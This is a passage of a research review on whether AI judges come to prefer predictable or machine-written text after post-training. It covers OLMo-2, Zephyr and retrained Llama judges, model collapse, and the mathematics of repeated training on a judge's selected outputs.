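After SFT, the typical probability that the outside reader assigned to a token rose from about 12% to 21% for Zephyr's stories and from 15% to 18% for OLMo-2's. The probability rose on all ten prompts for Zephyr and on eight or nine for OLMo-2, depending on the stage. Zephyr may have changed more because its SFT data was all conversation.

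By the outside reader's scores, nearly all the change came with SFT, and DPO slightly reversed it. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that students pick up much more of a model's style by imitating its answers than by training on its verdicts. Within each family, however, the stories became still more familiar at DPO. Part of the overall change in familiarity comes from the measure itself, because the base and final models help score their own stories, which they predict easily. But this doesn't affect the fall from −0.121 to −0.567 between OLMo-2's SFT and DPO stories, because neither of the scoring models wrote them.

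Other measures show that post-training changes models' writing. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base and post-trained models continue the same human-written openings, and kept only continuations close in length to the human original. Pangram, a detector of AI text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and only 9.2% of the base models'. Models wrote both sets, so the detector must be responding mainly to features that post-training adds.

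In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2, through two versions of its post-training and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. In the version whose SFT data came from two models, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety and DPO removed another 4 points. In the version with broader data, variety after SFT was 38% below the base model's, and DPO removed another 23 points. The two versions are not independent, because the second's SFT started from the first's SFT model, but the result still suggests that the choice of data affects which stage narrows the writing most.

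### Getting a verdict from a base model

Nik Khah and Bahreini gave each judge a text containing a prompt and two stories, A and B, and ending with "The more creative response is Response". They compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token rather than asking for a written verdict, because base models don't reliably follow instructions. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the two results.

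A second version replaced "creative" with "better". The code left "more" in place, so the judges' input read "The more better response". Both SFT judges still passed when the researchers repeated part of the test with correct grammar.

That test checked competence by pairing intact stories with copies whose words were in random order. To pass, a judge had to prefer the intact story in at least 80% of 60 pairs. Without this check, a base model that couldn't judge at all might look unbiased, and if training then taught it to judge, that ability might look like a new bias. All seven judges passed when asked which story was better, so their verdicts on that question are more trustworthy.

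Each judge then compared 200 pairs of intact stories, all written by the other family. To separate a preference for predictable stories from a preference for long ones, Nik Khah and Bahreini fitted this equation to each judge's choices:

p = a + b · (difference in surprise score) + c · (difference in log length)

Here p is the probability of choosing the first story of a pair, and each difference is the first story's value minus the second's. If b is negative, the judge prefers the more predictable story. For example, OLMo-2's base judge had a b of −0.057, and the stories in a pair differed in surprise score by 0.40 on average. Multiplying 0.057 by 0.40 gives 0.023, so the judge chose the more predictable story about 2.3 percentage points more often than it would have if both were equally predictable.

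### The judges' preferences barely moved

If judging had changed along with writing, b would have become steadily more negative with training. These are the values for "better":

| Stage | OLMo-2 judge | Zephyr judge |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.057 | +0.024 |
| SFT | −0.048 | +0.023 |
| DPO | −0.064 | +0.076 |
| Final | −0.069 | Same model as DPO |

OLMo-2's final judge moved toward predictable stories by 0.012, or about half a point on an average pair. Zephyr's estimate moved the other way. When another model measured the stories' predictability, Zephyr's DPO judge leaned more toward predictable ones than its base judge did, but only by about half a point.

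Ten prompts leave a lot of uncertainty, so the researchers also estimated how much the judges' lean toward predictable stories could have grown without being detected. They resampled the prompts 5,000 times and compared each trained judge with its base judge each time. The largest upper bound on growth, at 95% confidence, was 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 on the widest pairs. On the same measure, OLMo-2's base judge leaned toward predictable stories by only about 2.6 points, so its lean could have doubled undetected.

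A 5-point shift is small compared with the preference for machine text in the product experiment, where models chose GPT-4's descriptions 53 points more often than people did, but it could still matter in training. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if a judge picks one kind of story 55% of the time, the reward gap is 0.2. With β at 0.1, the theoretical optimum would multiply the odds of that kind of story by about 7. The study therefore rules out a large change in these judges' preference for predictable stories, but not a smaller one that could still affect a writer trained on their judgments. It also covers only one generation, and small shifts could add up over several.

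Only OLMo-2's base judge had a preference for predictable stories that was statistically distinguishable from zero, so some of this preference may come from pretraining. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), most of the ten reward models gave higher scores to more common English words, perhaps also because of their base models. For some prompts, though, the effect largely disappeared after the researchers accounted for whether the words were positive or negative.

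The results also weaken the argument that a model's judging must follow its writing because its probabilities define an implicit reward. Apart from sign and scale, the measure of familiarity within the family is that implicit reward per token, with the base model as the starting point. For each family's trained model, the other family's final stories were also more familiar than that other family's base stories, by about 0.3 per token. The trained model's implicit reward for such stories had therefore risen, but its verdicts showed no clear shift toward predictable writing.

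*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such a split. The study compared six base models, including OLMo-2's, with their post-trained versions on a different task: identifying whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activations did this well at every stage. The models' own answers were often no better than chance, and post-training made them worse on average. Where checkpoints from each stage were available, most of the change came with SFT. Post-training seems to have changed how the models used their internal representations to answer more than it changed the representations themselves.

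Laubrock then added about 2,000 correctly labeled examples of this task to 20,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned OLMo-2's base model on them. Its answers improved for newspaper and textbook material but became systematically wrong for chat messages. The experiment shows that a little training on a judging task can change a model's verdicts a lot, in a direction that depends on the material, although it tested whether the model could detect AI text, not whether it preferred it. None of the post-training datasets for OLMo-2 or Zephyr was built to teach judging. A model like DeepSeek-V4, whose developers train it as a judge, might change more.

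### Length, position and the word "creative"

Training did change how the judges treated length, whose effect is given by c in the equation above. When Zephyr was asked which story was better, c rose from 0.071 for the base judge to 0.175 for the DPO judge. Assuming natural logarithms, the base judge favored a story twice as long as its rival by about 5 points, and the DPO judge by about 12. When the judges were asked which story was more creative, longer stories gained an advantage after training in both families.

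Length is a feature of machine style, so Zephyr's judge moved toward part of that style, though not toward predictability. OLMo-2's judges moved the other way on "better". The base judge favored the shorter of two such stories by about 5 points, and the final judge by 11. The 220-token limit may be partly responsible. It cut off the longest stories, so a judge that preferred finished stories would seem to prefer short ones.

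The order of the stories also affected the judges more after training. On the question about creativity, swapping the order changed the OLMo-2 base judge's probability of choosing a given story by 0.15 on average. For the final judge, the average change was 0.37. Zephyr's figure rose from 0.15 to 0.21.

The most striking change was in the competence check. The table shows how often each judge chose the intact story over the scrambled one:

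| Stage | OLMo-2, asked for "more creative" | Zephyr, asked for "more creative" | OLMo-2, asked for "better" | Zephyr, asked for "better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 95% | 88% | 100% | 97% |
| SFT | 47% | 13% | 97% | 88% |
| DPO | 47% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Final | 48% | Same model as DPO | 98% | Same model as DPO |

OLMo-2's trained judges mostly answered "A" whichever story came first, so they chose each story about 50% of the time. Zephyr's SFT judge chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Using the chat format from the models' training made no difference, but replacing "creative" with "better" did. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that the Zephyr judge treats "creative" as "unusual", with no minimum standard of quality. OpenAI's models similarly gave nonsense high literary ratings in Heilig's tests.

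A judge that rewards scrambled words would push a writer away from predictable prose, which is the opposite of what entrenchment would do. But a developer who used such a judge to reward creativity could not count on it to reward good writing. On pairs of intact stories, the trained judges' creativity verdicts did vary with the text, and none of them favored predictable stories more than its base judge did.

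### Limits of the comparison

Every pair in the main test compared stories from two different training stages. Because training made the stories more predictable, the more predictable story usually came from the later stage, and the judges' choices may have reflected something else that changed between stages. For example, training might have strengthened a judge's preference for predictable wording but also made it less likely to choose stories that end with a neat moral, as trained writers' stories often do. If both features appear mostly in the same stories, the two changes would cancel, and b would stay flat.

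Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to correct for this by adding the difference in stage to the equation, using only pairs of longer stories. OLMo-2's b for "better" then rose from −0.032 at base to +0.011 at the final stage. Because adding one variable reversed the sign, they claim only that they did not find the expected drift, not that trained judges prefer either kind of story.

No model judged stories from its own family, where a growing preference seems most likely. About two-thirds of the change in how familiar OLMo-2's stories were to its trained model did not appear in Zephyr's trained model, so that part was specific to the OLMo-2 family. A laboratory that uses its own model as a judge would be exposed to the family-specific part as well as the shared part, but this study can't show how the judge's verdicts would change.

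Predictability is also only one part of machine style, and the study did not test whether judges came to like other parts, such as stock phrases or heavy formatting. Different measures of style can move in opposite directions. In the Olmo 3 experiment by Karouzos and colleagues, stories written after post-training were 63% less varied in meaning than the base model's, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A judge could come to prefer the usual plots of machine stories without preferring predictable words.

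The models in both families are small and no longer recent, and the judges answered in a single token. Larger judges that reason before answering might behave differently.

### Trying to hold quality fixed

In the Olmo 3 experiment, an AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The judge may have liked the style of these more predictable stories, or the stories may have been better, in which case preferring them isn't a bias. The win rate doesn't show which explanation is right.

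Nik Khah and Bahreini planned a follow-up to solve this problem and the mixing of stages. Zephyr's final model would write all the stories, and each pair would differ in predictability but not in quality, and only slightly in length. Before showing any pair to a judge, the researchers rated a sample for coherence from 1 to 5, without knowing which story was meant to be less predictable. The less predictable stories each had to score at least 3, with a median of at least 4.

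They tried three ways of making the less predictable stories:

- **Asking for them.** An instruction to write something with a probability below 10% had no clear effect. If anything, the stories became slightly more predictable, perhaps because the model turned to melodrama such as apocalypses and last calls.
- **Raising the temperature.** This setting makes unlikely tokens more likely. At 1.3 instead of 1.0, the less likely of two words goes from a probability of 10% to about 16%. The surprise score rose by 0.77 on average, but the four sampled stories scored only 2, 3, 4 and 4 for coherence, while the ordinary stories they were paired with all scored 5. In one of them, a river appears on a map, "hasn't existed for centuries" in the next line, and is then missing from the map.
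- **Selecting from ordinary stories.** Stories written at the normal temperature already differ in predictability, so the researchers paired the more and less predictable ones. The difference was 0.18 on parts of the stories that they had not used to choose the pairs. In the four widest pairs, the less predictable stories scored 1, 2, 4 and 4.5.

Neither method that lowered predictability met the standard, so the researchers did not show the pairs to a judge. They had preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs they read, and a judge that did the same might be choosing the better story rather than showing a bias. Eight pairs are too few to show how closely predictability and quality are linked in general. The selected stories are also weak evidence of a link, because the more predictable stories paired with them scored only 2, 3, 3.5 and 4.

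Higher temperature is a crude tool because it makes all unlikely words more common, whether they are original or wrong. The surprise score doesn't separate the two either. In the three stories with broken logic, only one of the seven sentences that broke it was in the most surprising quarter of its story's sentences, and several of the most surprising sentences were openings or odd premises. Similarly, *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found that a statistical measure of how new a text's wording was did not improve predictions of readers' preferences once an AI judge's ratings of novelty were included.

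Studies of self-preference control for quality in other ways, but their methods don't transfer easily. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) replaced words with synonyms. Because this could have made the answers worse, the study also measured how much the same edits changed a judge's verdicts on other models' answers. A preference for predictable text would affect those verdicts too, so this comparison couldn't isolate it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks another model's equally wrong answer. This method requires questions with known answers.

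For stories, the most practical control is human judgment. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) provides 1,800 pairs of creative texts with human preferences. Both texts in each pair are grammatical, factually accurate and similar in length. Standard reward models agreed with people on only 52.7% of the pairs. Researchers could have a model's base and trained versions judge such pairs, then test whether the trained version's mistakes favor the more predictable text more often than the base version's do.

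Another option is to use human-written stories, which can be unpredictable but still coherent. Tutone and colleagues have collected human ratings for 100 of them, and pairing stories with similar ratings would hold quality roughly fixed. But each story has only about two ratings, so the matches would be imprecise, and a convincing test would need more raters.

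## A judge retrained on human text, one model's text or several models' text

The OLMo-2 and Zephyr families had no version trained on human text for comparison. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) trained copies of the same model on answers to the same questions, written by people, by one model or by four models. They then had each copy judge news summaries.

### The training data

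Schaffelder and Gatt started from two finished assistants, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They used Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 requests, from factual questions to creative writing, with human answers, and set a tenth of it aside for testing.

For the single-source data, one Llama model answered all the training questions. For the multi-source data, four models from different developers, including one Llama model, each answered a quarter of them. The 8B model trained only on text by small models, so it wrote its own single-source data. The 70B model trained in separate runs on text by small, medium and large models, with single-source data from Llama 8B, itself and Llama 405B respectively. All the training was supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

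The human answers averaged 79 tokens, compared with 243 for the models' answers, and were far harder for the 8B model to predict. Its median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on other small models' answers and 7.04 on human ones. This means it typically gave the next token a probability of 76% in its own text and 14% in human text, so training on human answers had much more to change in the model.

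### Effects on the model's writing

The table shows how each kind of data changed the 8B model. The first column is the original model's perplexity on the retrained model's answers, and the second is the retrained model's perplexity on the human test answers. A diversity score of 100 would mean that no word or short phrase repeats within an answer.

| Training data | Perplexity of its answers | Perplexity on human answers | Lexical diversity |
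|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.30 | 8.33 | 75.1 |
| Its own text | 1.26 | 11.04 | 73.1 |
| Four models' text | 1.38 | 6.88 | 75.5 |
| Human text | 2.68 | 4.34 | 76.6 |

Training a model on its own text made its writing less varied and human text harder for it to predict. Training on text by four models made its writing more varied and human text easier to predict, though much less than training on human text did. The pattern was similar for the 70B model, whose lexical diversity fell from 78.1 to 75.8 after training on its own text and rose to 80.6 after training on human text. Its wording was also more varied after training on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones.

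The diversity scores are less conclusive than the perplexities. A model trained on short human answers probably writes shorter answers, which have less room for repetition. When Schaffelder and Gatt compared wording across 100 answers instead of within each one, the human-trained 8B model had the least varied wording of the four. They found no significant differences in how much the answers varied in meaning.

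### Two bias scores

For the judging test, four models summarized 100 news articles from CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection that comes with human summaries. For each article, the judge compared every pair of the five summaries (four from models and one human) in both orders and chose which text was "of higher quality". Its score for the first text was p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), where p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities it gave to choosing the first and second text. A source's preference score is the average of its scores over all its comparisons.

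Self-preference is the score for Llama's summaries minus the average score for the other three models. Pro-synthetic bias, the study's measure of a shared preference for machine text, is the average score for all four models minus the score for the human summaries. Neither measure corrects for real differences in quality, but every copy of a judge scored the same summaries, so changes in the scores must come from the judge.

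| Judge | Training data | Self-preference | Pro-synthetic bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 0.258 | 0.558 |
| 8B | Its own text | 0.193 | 0.368 |
| 8B | Four small models | 0.159 | 0.309 |
| 8B | People | −0.013 | −0.013 |
| 70B | None | 0.238 | 0.620 |
| 70B | Llama 8B | 0.122 | 0.598 |
| 70B | Its own text | 0.179 | 0.613 |
| 70B | Llama 405B | 0.149 | 0.613 |
| 70B | Four small models | 0.115 | 0.488 |
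| 70B | Four medium models | 0.126 | 0.608 |
| 70B | Four large models | 0.122 | 0.613 |
| 70B | People | 0.060 | 0.498 |

Both scores fell in every condition. Training on human text removed both biases in the 8B judge, while the 70B judge kept most of its preference for machine summaries whatever it trained on. Text by four small models reduced that preference as much as human text did, so the reduction may not depend on human authorship.

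In every comparison, a judge retrained on several models' text showed less self-preference than one retrained on the same amount of text from a single model. The difference was usually small, though, and the study gives no margins of error for these scores. The single-source text all comes from Llama, while three-quarters of the multi-source text comes from other developers' models, which have their own style and alignment. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of diversity.

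### Why the model's own text didn't increase the bias

If training on machine text entrenched a preference for it, the single-source judges should have become more biased. One reason they didn't is that the pro-synthetic score had almost no room to rise. The five preference scores must average 0.5, so if the human summaries score h, the models average (2.5 − h)/4, and

pro-synthetic bias = (2.5 − h)/4 − h = 0.625 − 1.25h

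The score can't exceed 0.625, and the 70B judge started at 0.620. The judge already almost never chose a human summary, so a stronger preference for machine text could hardly have raised the score.

The 8B judge had slightly more room, and its bias fell substantially. Its preference scores, shown here as percentages, suggest why.

| Summaries by | Original judge | Own text | Four models' text | Human text |
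|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 80 | 72 | 68 | 49 |
| Qwen 7B | 57 | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemma 9B | 59 | 57 | 57 | 49 |
| Falcon 10B | 49 | 47 | 47 | 50 |
| People | 5 | 21 | 25 | 51 |

Training on its own text quadrupled the score of the human summaries. That is hard to explain as a change of taste, since the same training had made human answers less predictable to the model. A loss of decisiveness explains it better. Suppose a share q of the judge's verdicts came to depend only on which text was listed first. Those verdicts average 50% over the two orders, so a source that used to score s would now score

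(1 − q)·s + q/2

With q at one-third, the original scores become 70, 55, 56, 49 and 20, all within about two points of the judge's scores after training on its own text. A q of 0.44 fits the multi-source column about as well, and a q near 1 fits the human column. The same numbers could also arise if the judge became less confident regardless of order. Either change could explain the pattern without a new preference for human writing.

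Fine-tuning on thousands of ordinary questions could easily have this effect, because none of the examples asked the model to compare two texts.

### Ratings tell a different story

Each judge also rated the summaries one at a time from 1 to 5. The average rating for the models' summaries minus the average for the human ones was:

| Training data | 8B judge | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 1.06 |
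| One model's text | 0.65 | 1.20 to 1.23 |
| Four models' text | 0.53 | 1.09 to 1.44 |
| Human text | 0.44 | 0.83 |

Here the gap between ratings of machine and human summaries could still grow, and training on machine text widened it in seven of eight conditions. For example, after training on text by four large models, the 70B judge's average rating of machine summaries rose from about 4.4 to 4.75, while its average for human summaries stayed at 3.3. Training on human text narrowed the gap for both judges.

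This is closer to what we would expect from entrenchment, but the evidence is still modest. Most of the changes are a few tenths of a point on 100 articles, and again have no margins of error. Self-preference also nearly disappeared in the ratings, where the original 70B judge rated Qwen's summaries above its own (4.56 to 4.40). Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that a forced choice magnifies small differences between competently written texts.

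The most reliable comparison is between copies trained on machine text and copies trained on human text, since both were fine-tuned. In the ratings, every machine-trained judge had a wider gap than the human-trained judge of the same size. In the forced choices, seven of the eight machine-trained judges had a higher pro-synthetic bias. Training on machine text therefore leaves a judge more favorable to machine summaries than training on human text does, though part of the difference may come from how much human text disrupts the model.

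### An unbiased judge or a broken one

The human-trained 8B judge scored every source between 49% and 51%. Schaffelder and Gatt describe this as eliminating the bias, but a judge that always answered "A" would also score every source at exactly 50%. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) used the same kind of test on CNN/DailyMail and another news collection. When the order of the summaries changed, Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices, GPT-3.5 reversed 58% and GPT-4 reversed 25%. Panickssery and colleagues checked their results by counting only the verdicts that did not reverse. Schaffelder and Gatt do not report how often their judges reversed.

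The scores are suspiciously even. With only 100 articles, a judge that made firm choices but favored no source would still give some sources scores a few points above or below 50%. If its choices were independent, five scores this close together would occur only about 3% of the time.

Other results suggest that training on human text caused general damage. On a set of harmful requests, where a well-written refusal could earn full marks, the 8B model's average quality rating fell from 4.95 to 2.79 out of 5 after training on human text, but stayed above 4.9 after training on machine text. The original Llama 70B gave these ratings, and its preference for machine text may have exaggerated the fall. But one answer was clearly poor, listing 52 nearly identical suggestions for stealing from an office.

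Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, saw similar damage in an older Llama model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on a sample of Dolly's human answers, also with LoRA. GPT-4 preferred the original model's answers to those of an earlier OpenAI model 66% of the time, but after fine-tuning this fell to 22%. When the model first rewrote the human answers in its own words and then trained on the rewrites, the figure was 62%. GPT-4's preference for longer answers could explain part of the drop, but not the decline in safe responses to harmful requests. The share of safe responses, which the researchers measured by keywords, fell from 99.8% to 81.7% with the human answers and only to 96.4% with the rewrites.

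Yet the human-trained 8B judge could still tell the summaries apart to some extent. It rated the four models' summaries between 4.05 and 4.11 and the human summaries 3.65. Its bias disappeared from its forced choices but shrank by only about a quarter in its ratings. The judge seems to have lost the ability to express a preference between two texts more than it lost the preference itself.

A judge model can also hold information internally that its output doesn't reflect. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score 1,600 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, then trained simple classifiers to predict experts' ratings from the models' internal activations. On fluency, the judges' scores agreed with the experts' ratings less than expected by chance (−0.42 and −0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement).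 Classifiers using a few dozen internal features reached 0.56 and 0.60. The rubric may explain some of the judges' poor agreement, since it penalized formatting problems and all the summaries were in lowercase. Applying the same method to the retrained Llama judges would show whether training removed their internal distinction between human and machine summaries or only stopped it from affecting their answers.

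A competence check like the one Nik Khah and Bahreini used for stories would be simpler. For a judge of summaries, one of the two options could be a scrambled summary or a summary of the wrong article. If the human-trained 8B judge also chose those half the time, its 50% score for human summaries would be uninformative.

### The human summaries were poor

Even a working judge should probably not choose the human summaries in CNN/DailyMail half the time. They began as bullet points that accompanied the articles on the news websites, not as continuous summaries. For Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, people rated them against summaries by language models:

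| Summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles | Faithful to the article | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries in the collection | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| Instruct Davinci, an early OpenAI model | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 |

*SummEval* (2020) collected expert ratings of the same kind of summary. The human-written summaries scored lower on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance than summaries that copied the article's first three sentences. Some of the human-written ones contained hyperlinks or click-bait for other articles.

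Choosing machine summaries over these is therefore mostly good judgment, and a judge that moves from 5% to 51% has probably moved away from readers' preferences. It is unclear how far it moved, or how much of the original 95% was bias, because nobody asked people to choose between the pairs that the Llama judges saw. The 70B judge trained on human text still rejected the human summaries about 90% of the time, but its score for Llama's summaries fell from 80% to 64%, below Qwen's 68%. It could still distinguish between sources and favored its own text much less, so it is better evidence than the 8B judge's even scores that training on human text reduces self-preference.

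AI judges can prefer human text when the human summaries are better. In Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, people ranked human summaries from five other collections above those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 66% to 90% of comparisons. When the same models judged summaries other than their own, they preferred the human text in 70% to 95% of comparisons. The human summaries had more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences, so the judges were choosing against machine style. The judges had to rate informativeness and faithfulness separately before ranking the summaries, which may have focused their rankings on content. Both people and AI judges gave the models an advantage mainly on coherence and similar matters of form.

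Suitable material for a fairer test of debiasing already exists. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues paid freelance writers to summarize 100 articles, half of them from CNN/DailyMail, in about 50 words each. In blind comparisons with Instruct Davinci's summaries of about the same length, readers as a group had no preference, although individual readers differed. A good judge should split its choices about evenly on these pairs but still reject the website bullet points, while a broken judge would split evenly on both.

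### What one round of fine-tuning can't test

Llama 3.1 had already been through post-training, and both versions strongly preferred the machine summaries before the experiment began. The study therefore tests whether more machine text adds to an existing preference. Starting from a base model would test whether machine text creates the preference, if the base model could do the judging task.

LoRA may also have weakened the effects, because it limits how much training can change a model. Schaffelder and Gatt did not use DPO or reinforcement learning, so their results concern synthetic data, not AI feedback. Repeatedly rewarding machine style could change a judge in ways that imitating a fixed set of answers does not. They also did not use the retrained models to generate training data for another round, so the study can't show whether the wider rating gaps would keep growing, or how much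 human text in each round would prevent that.

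## Repeated training on selected machine text: the mathematics

Few experiments run for enough rounds to show how far a style would eventually spread, so researchers have calculated the end result for simplified models of training. The best-known calculation doesn't include a judge.

### Model collapse

When each model learns only from its predecessor's output, successive models gradually lose information about the original data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called this process model collapse. Early on, the models lose information about rare events. Later, their output has little in common with the original data and often varies much less.

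The main cause is sampling error. Suppose a phrase makes up one in a million words of the training data, and the model then writes a million words for its successor. The phrase has a 37% chance of not appearing in that text, and if it doesn't, a model that learns only from that text can't recover it. Errors also arise if a model is too simple to represent the data, or if training fails to find the best fit.

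Over enough rounds, chance eliminates all but one kind of output. Each kind's probability of surviving equals its share of the original data. If 30% of the first model's outputs were in machine style and the rest were plain, machine style would have a 30% chance of taking over. Sampling error therefore reduces variety without favoring any style. It also takes longer to eliminate common features. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

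Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. Each model generated a new dataset of the same size, and the next model trained on that dataset. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. When every round of training included 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

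Beam search may have contributed to the rise in predictable text, which looks like a move toward machine style. The models generated text with this method, which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable ones. It therefore selects for predictability in every round, much as a biased judge would.

### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most such studies replace the old data in each round, whereas on the web new text is added to what is already there. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories, and had each model write a new dataset of the same size. Error on stories like the originals rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old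 ones.

For linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, they calculated the error exactly. If the first model's error is E, the error after n rounds is:

- replacing: E · n
- accumulating: E · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the original with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. The i-th dataset makes up 1/i of the data when it arrives, so the effect of its noise shrinks by the same factor. Squaring the error turns 1/i into 1/i².

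GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in the language experiment was already machine text. The result shows that models can retain the distribution of their original training data, whether people or machines wrote that data.

Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. When an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off, one team called this collapse because the error had risen, and another did not because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic predictions depend mostly on developers deleting all their old data. They consider this unrealistic, but regard the loss of rare material as a real threat. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable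 when training uses no real data. For style, the loss of rare material matters most, because a model's average error can stay low while unusual ways of writing disappear.

### Training on a judge's winners

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) adds selection to the mathematics of repeated training. Its example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers users four pictures. Users enlarge their favorite, and a public dataset contains only the enlarged pictures.

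In their model, each round has three steps. The current model produces K candidates, a judge picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's reward, and the next model learns to imitate the winners. With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If the next model learns from nothing else, then

E_new[e^r] ≥ E_old[e^r] + ((K − 1)/K) · Var_old[e^r] / e^(r_max)

where E is the average over a model's outputs, Var is the variance and r_max is the highest reward that the first model's outputs can reach. The average keeps rising as long as some outputs have higher rewards than others. In the limit, the model produces only outputs with the highest reward.

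Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the outputs with the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to one another. Variety therefore disappears only where it affects the reward. If the judge rewarded only machine style, every story would end up in machine style, but the original mix of subjects would remain. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that fits it perfectly. With finite samples, the variety of subjects would shrink too, as in model collapse.

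This loop doesn't use reinforcement learning, but when K is very large, t rounds of imitating winners have the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning with the penalty β set to 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to a β of 0.1, where a judge's 60/40 preference for machine-style answers multiplies the odds of such an answer by 58. The effect is weaker when K is smaller.

Real data limits the drift but does not prevent it. If the first model matches the real data, the average of e^r still ends up higher than it started, but the distance from the real data stays bounded as long as real data makes up more than (K − 1)/K of each round, where K is the number of candidates the judge chooses from. That threshold is half for two candidates and three-quarters for four. With two candidates and 80% human text, no kind of output can become more than a third more common than it is in the human text.

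An experiment with images shows how a judge could spread a style it wasn't instructed to favor. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image model for ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When the reward was the probability that a classifier gave to "airplane", the model ended up producing almost only airplanes. When the reward was the highest probability the classifier gave to any class, the class proportions still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier gave higher probabilities for some classes than for others. With two-thirds real data, the proportions stayed about even, while the average reward rose and then leveled off. A rubric for "clarity" could spread machine style in the same way if the judge tends to rate machine-style text as clearer.

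### An illustration with a single style

The following calculation applies this theory to one style. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real model. Suppose a share p of a model's outputs is in machine style and the rest is plain. A judge compares random pairs of outputs, and the winners become training data for the next model. When a pair contains one text of each kind, the judge picks the machine-style one with probability w. A fraction λ of the training data is human text without the style. The next model's share is then

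p′ = (1 − λ) · [p² + 2p(1 − p)w]

The p² covers pairs in which both texts are in machine style, so the winner must be too. The other term covers mixed pairs.

With w at 0.6 and no human text, a style that starts at 50% rises to 55%, 60% and 65% over three rounds and reaches 89% after ten. With 10% human text in each round, it settles near 44%, whether it starts above or below that level.

While the style is rare, nearly every machine-style text competes against a plain one. It wins with probability w instead of one-half, so selection multiplies the style's share by 2w, and adding human text multiplies it by 1 − λ. The style dies out if the product of the two is below 1, which means

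λ > 1 − 1/(2w)

This takes 17% human text when w is 0.6 and 35% when w is 0.77. Five judges chose machine-written product descriptions over human ones about 77% of the time on average, but their bias is probably weaker when both texts come from the same model, because such texts differ less.

Accumulating data slows selection but doesn't stop it. Suppose the winners of each round join a growing pool of equal batches, with no new human text. With w at 0.6, ten rounds raise the style's share from 50% to 60%, instead of to 89%, and reaching 90% would take tens of thousands of rounds. But the share keeps growing toward 100%. In the regression example, the i-th batch added 1/i² to the error, and those additions have a finite sum, whereas here the i-th batch shifts the average in proportion to 1/i, and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit.

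If human text also contains some of the style, the style can't die out. For example, when 5% of the human text has it, λ is 20% and w is 0.6, the style settles at about 15% of outputs, three times its share in human text.

### Repeated fine-tuning with and without selection

When a model is trained on all of another model's output, w is 0.5, and the formula predicts that a style's share will stay the same without human text. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave Qwen and Llama models traits such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone, then fine-tuned each new model on its predecessor's output. Without selection, the traits mostly held steady or faded. A trait grew substantially in only 12 of the 270 runs in which the models wrote free-form documents.

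When Roe and colleagues used DPO, they marked the latest model's answers as preferred to the original model's and kept training the same model from round to round. Traits grew reliably under this setup, in some runs to an extreme. One model with the effusive tone ended up writing strings of very short sentences such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." Variety, measured by how many continuations were plausible under the model, initially rose along with the trait.

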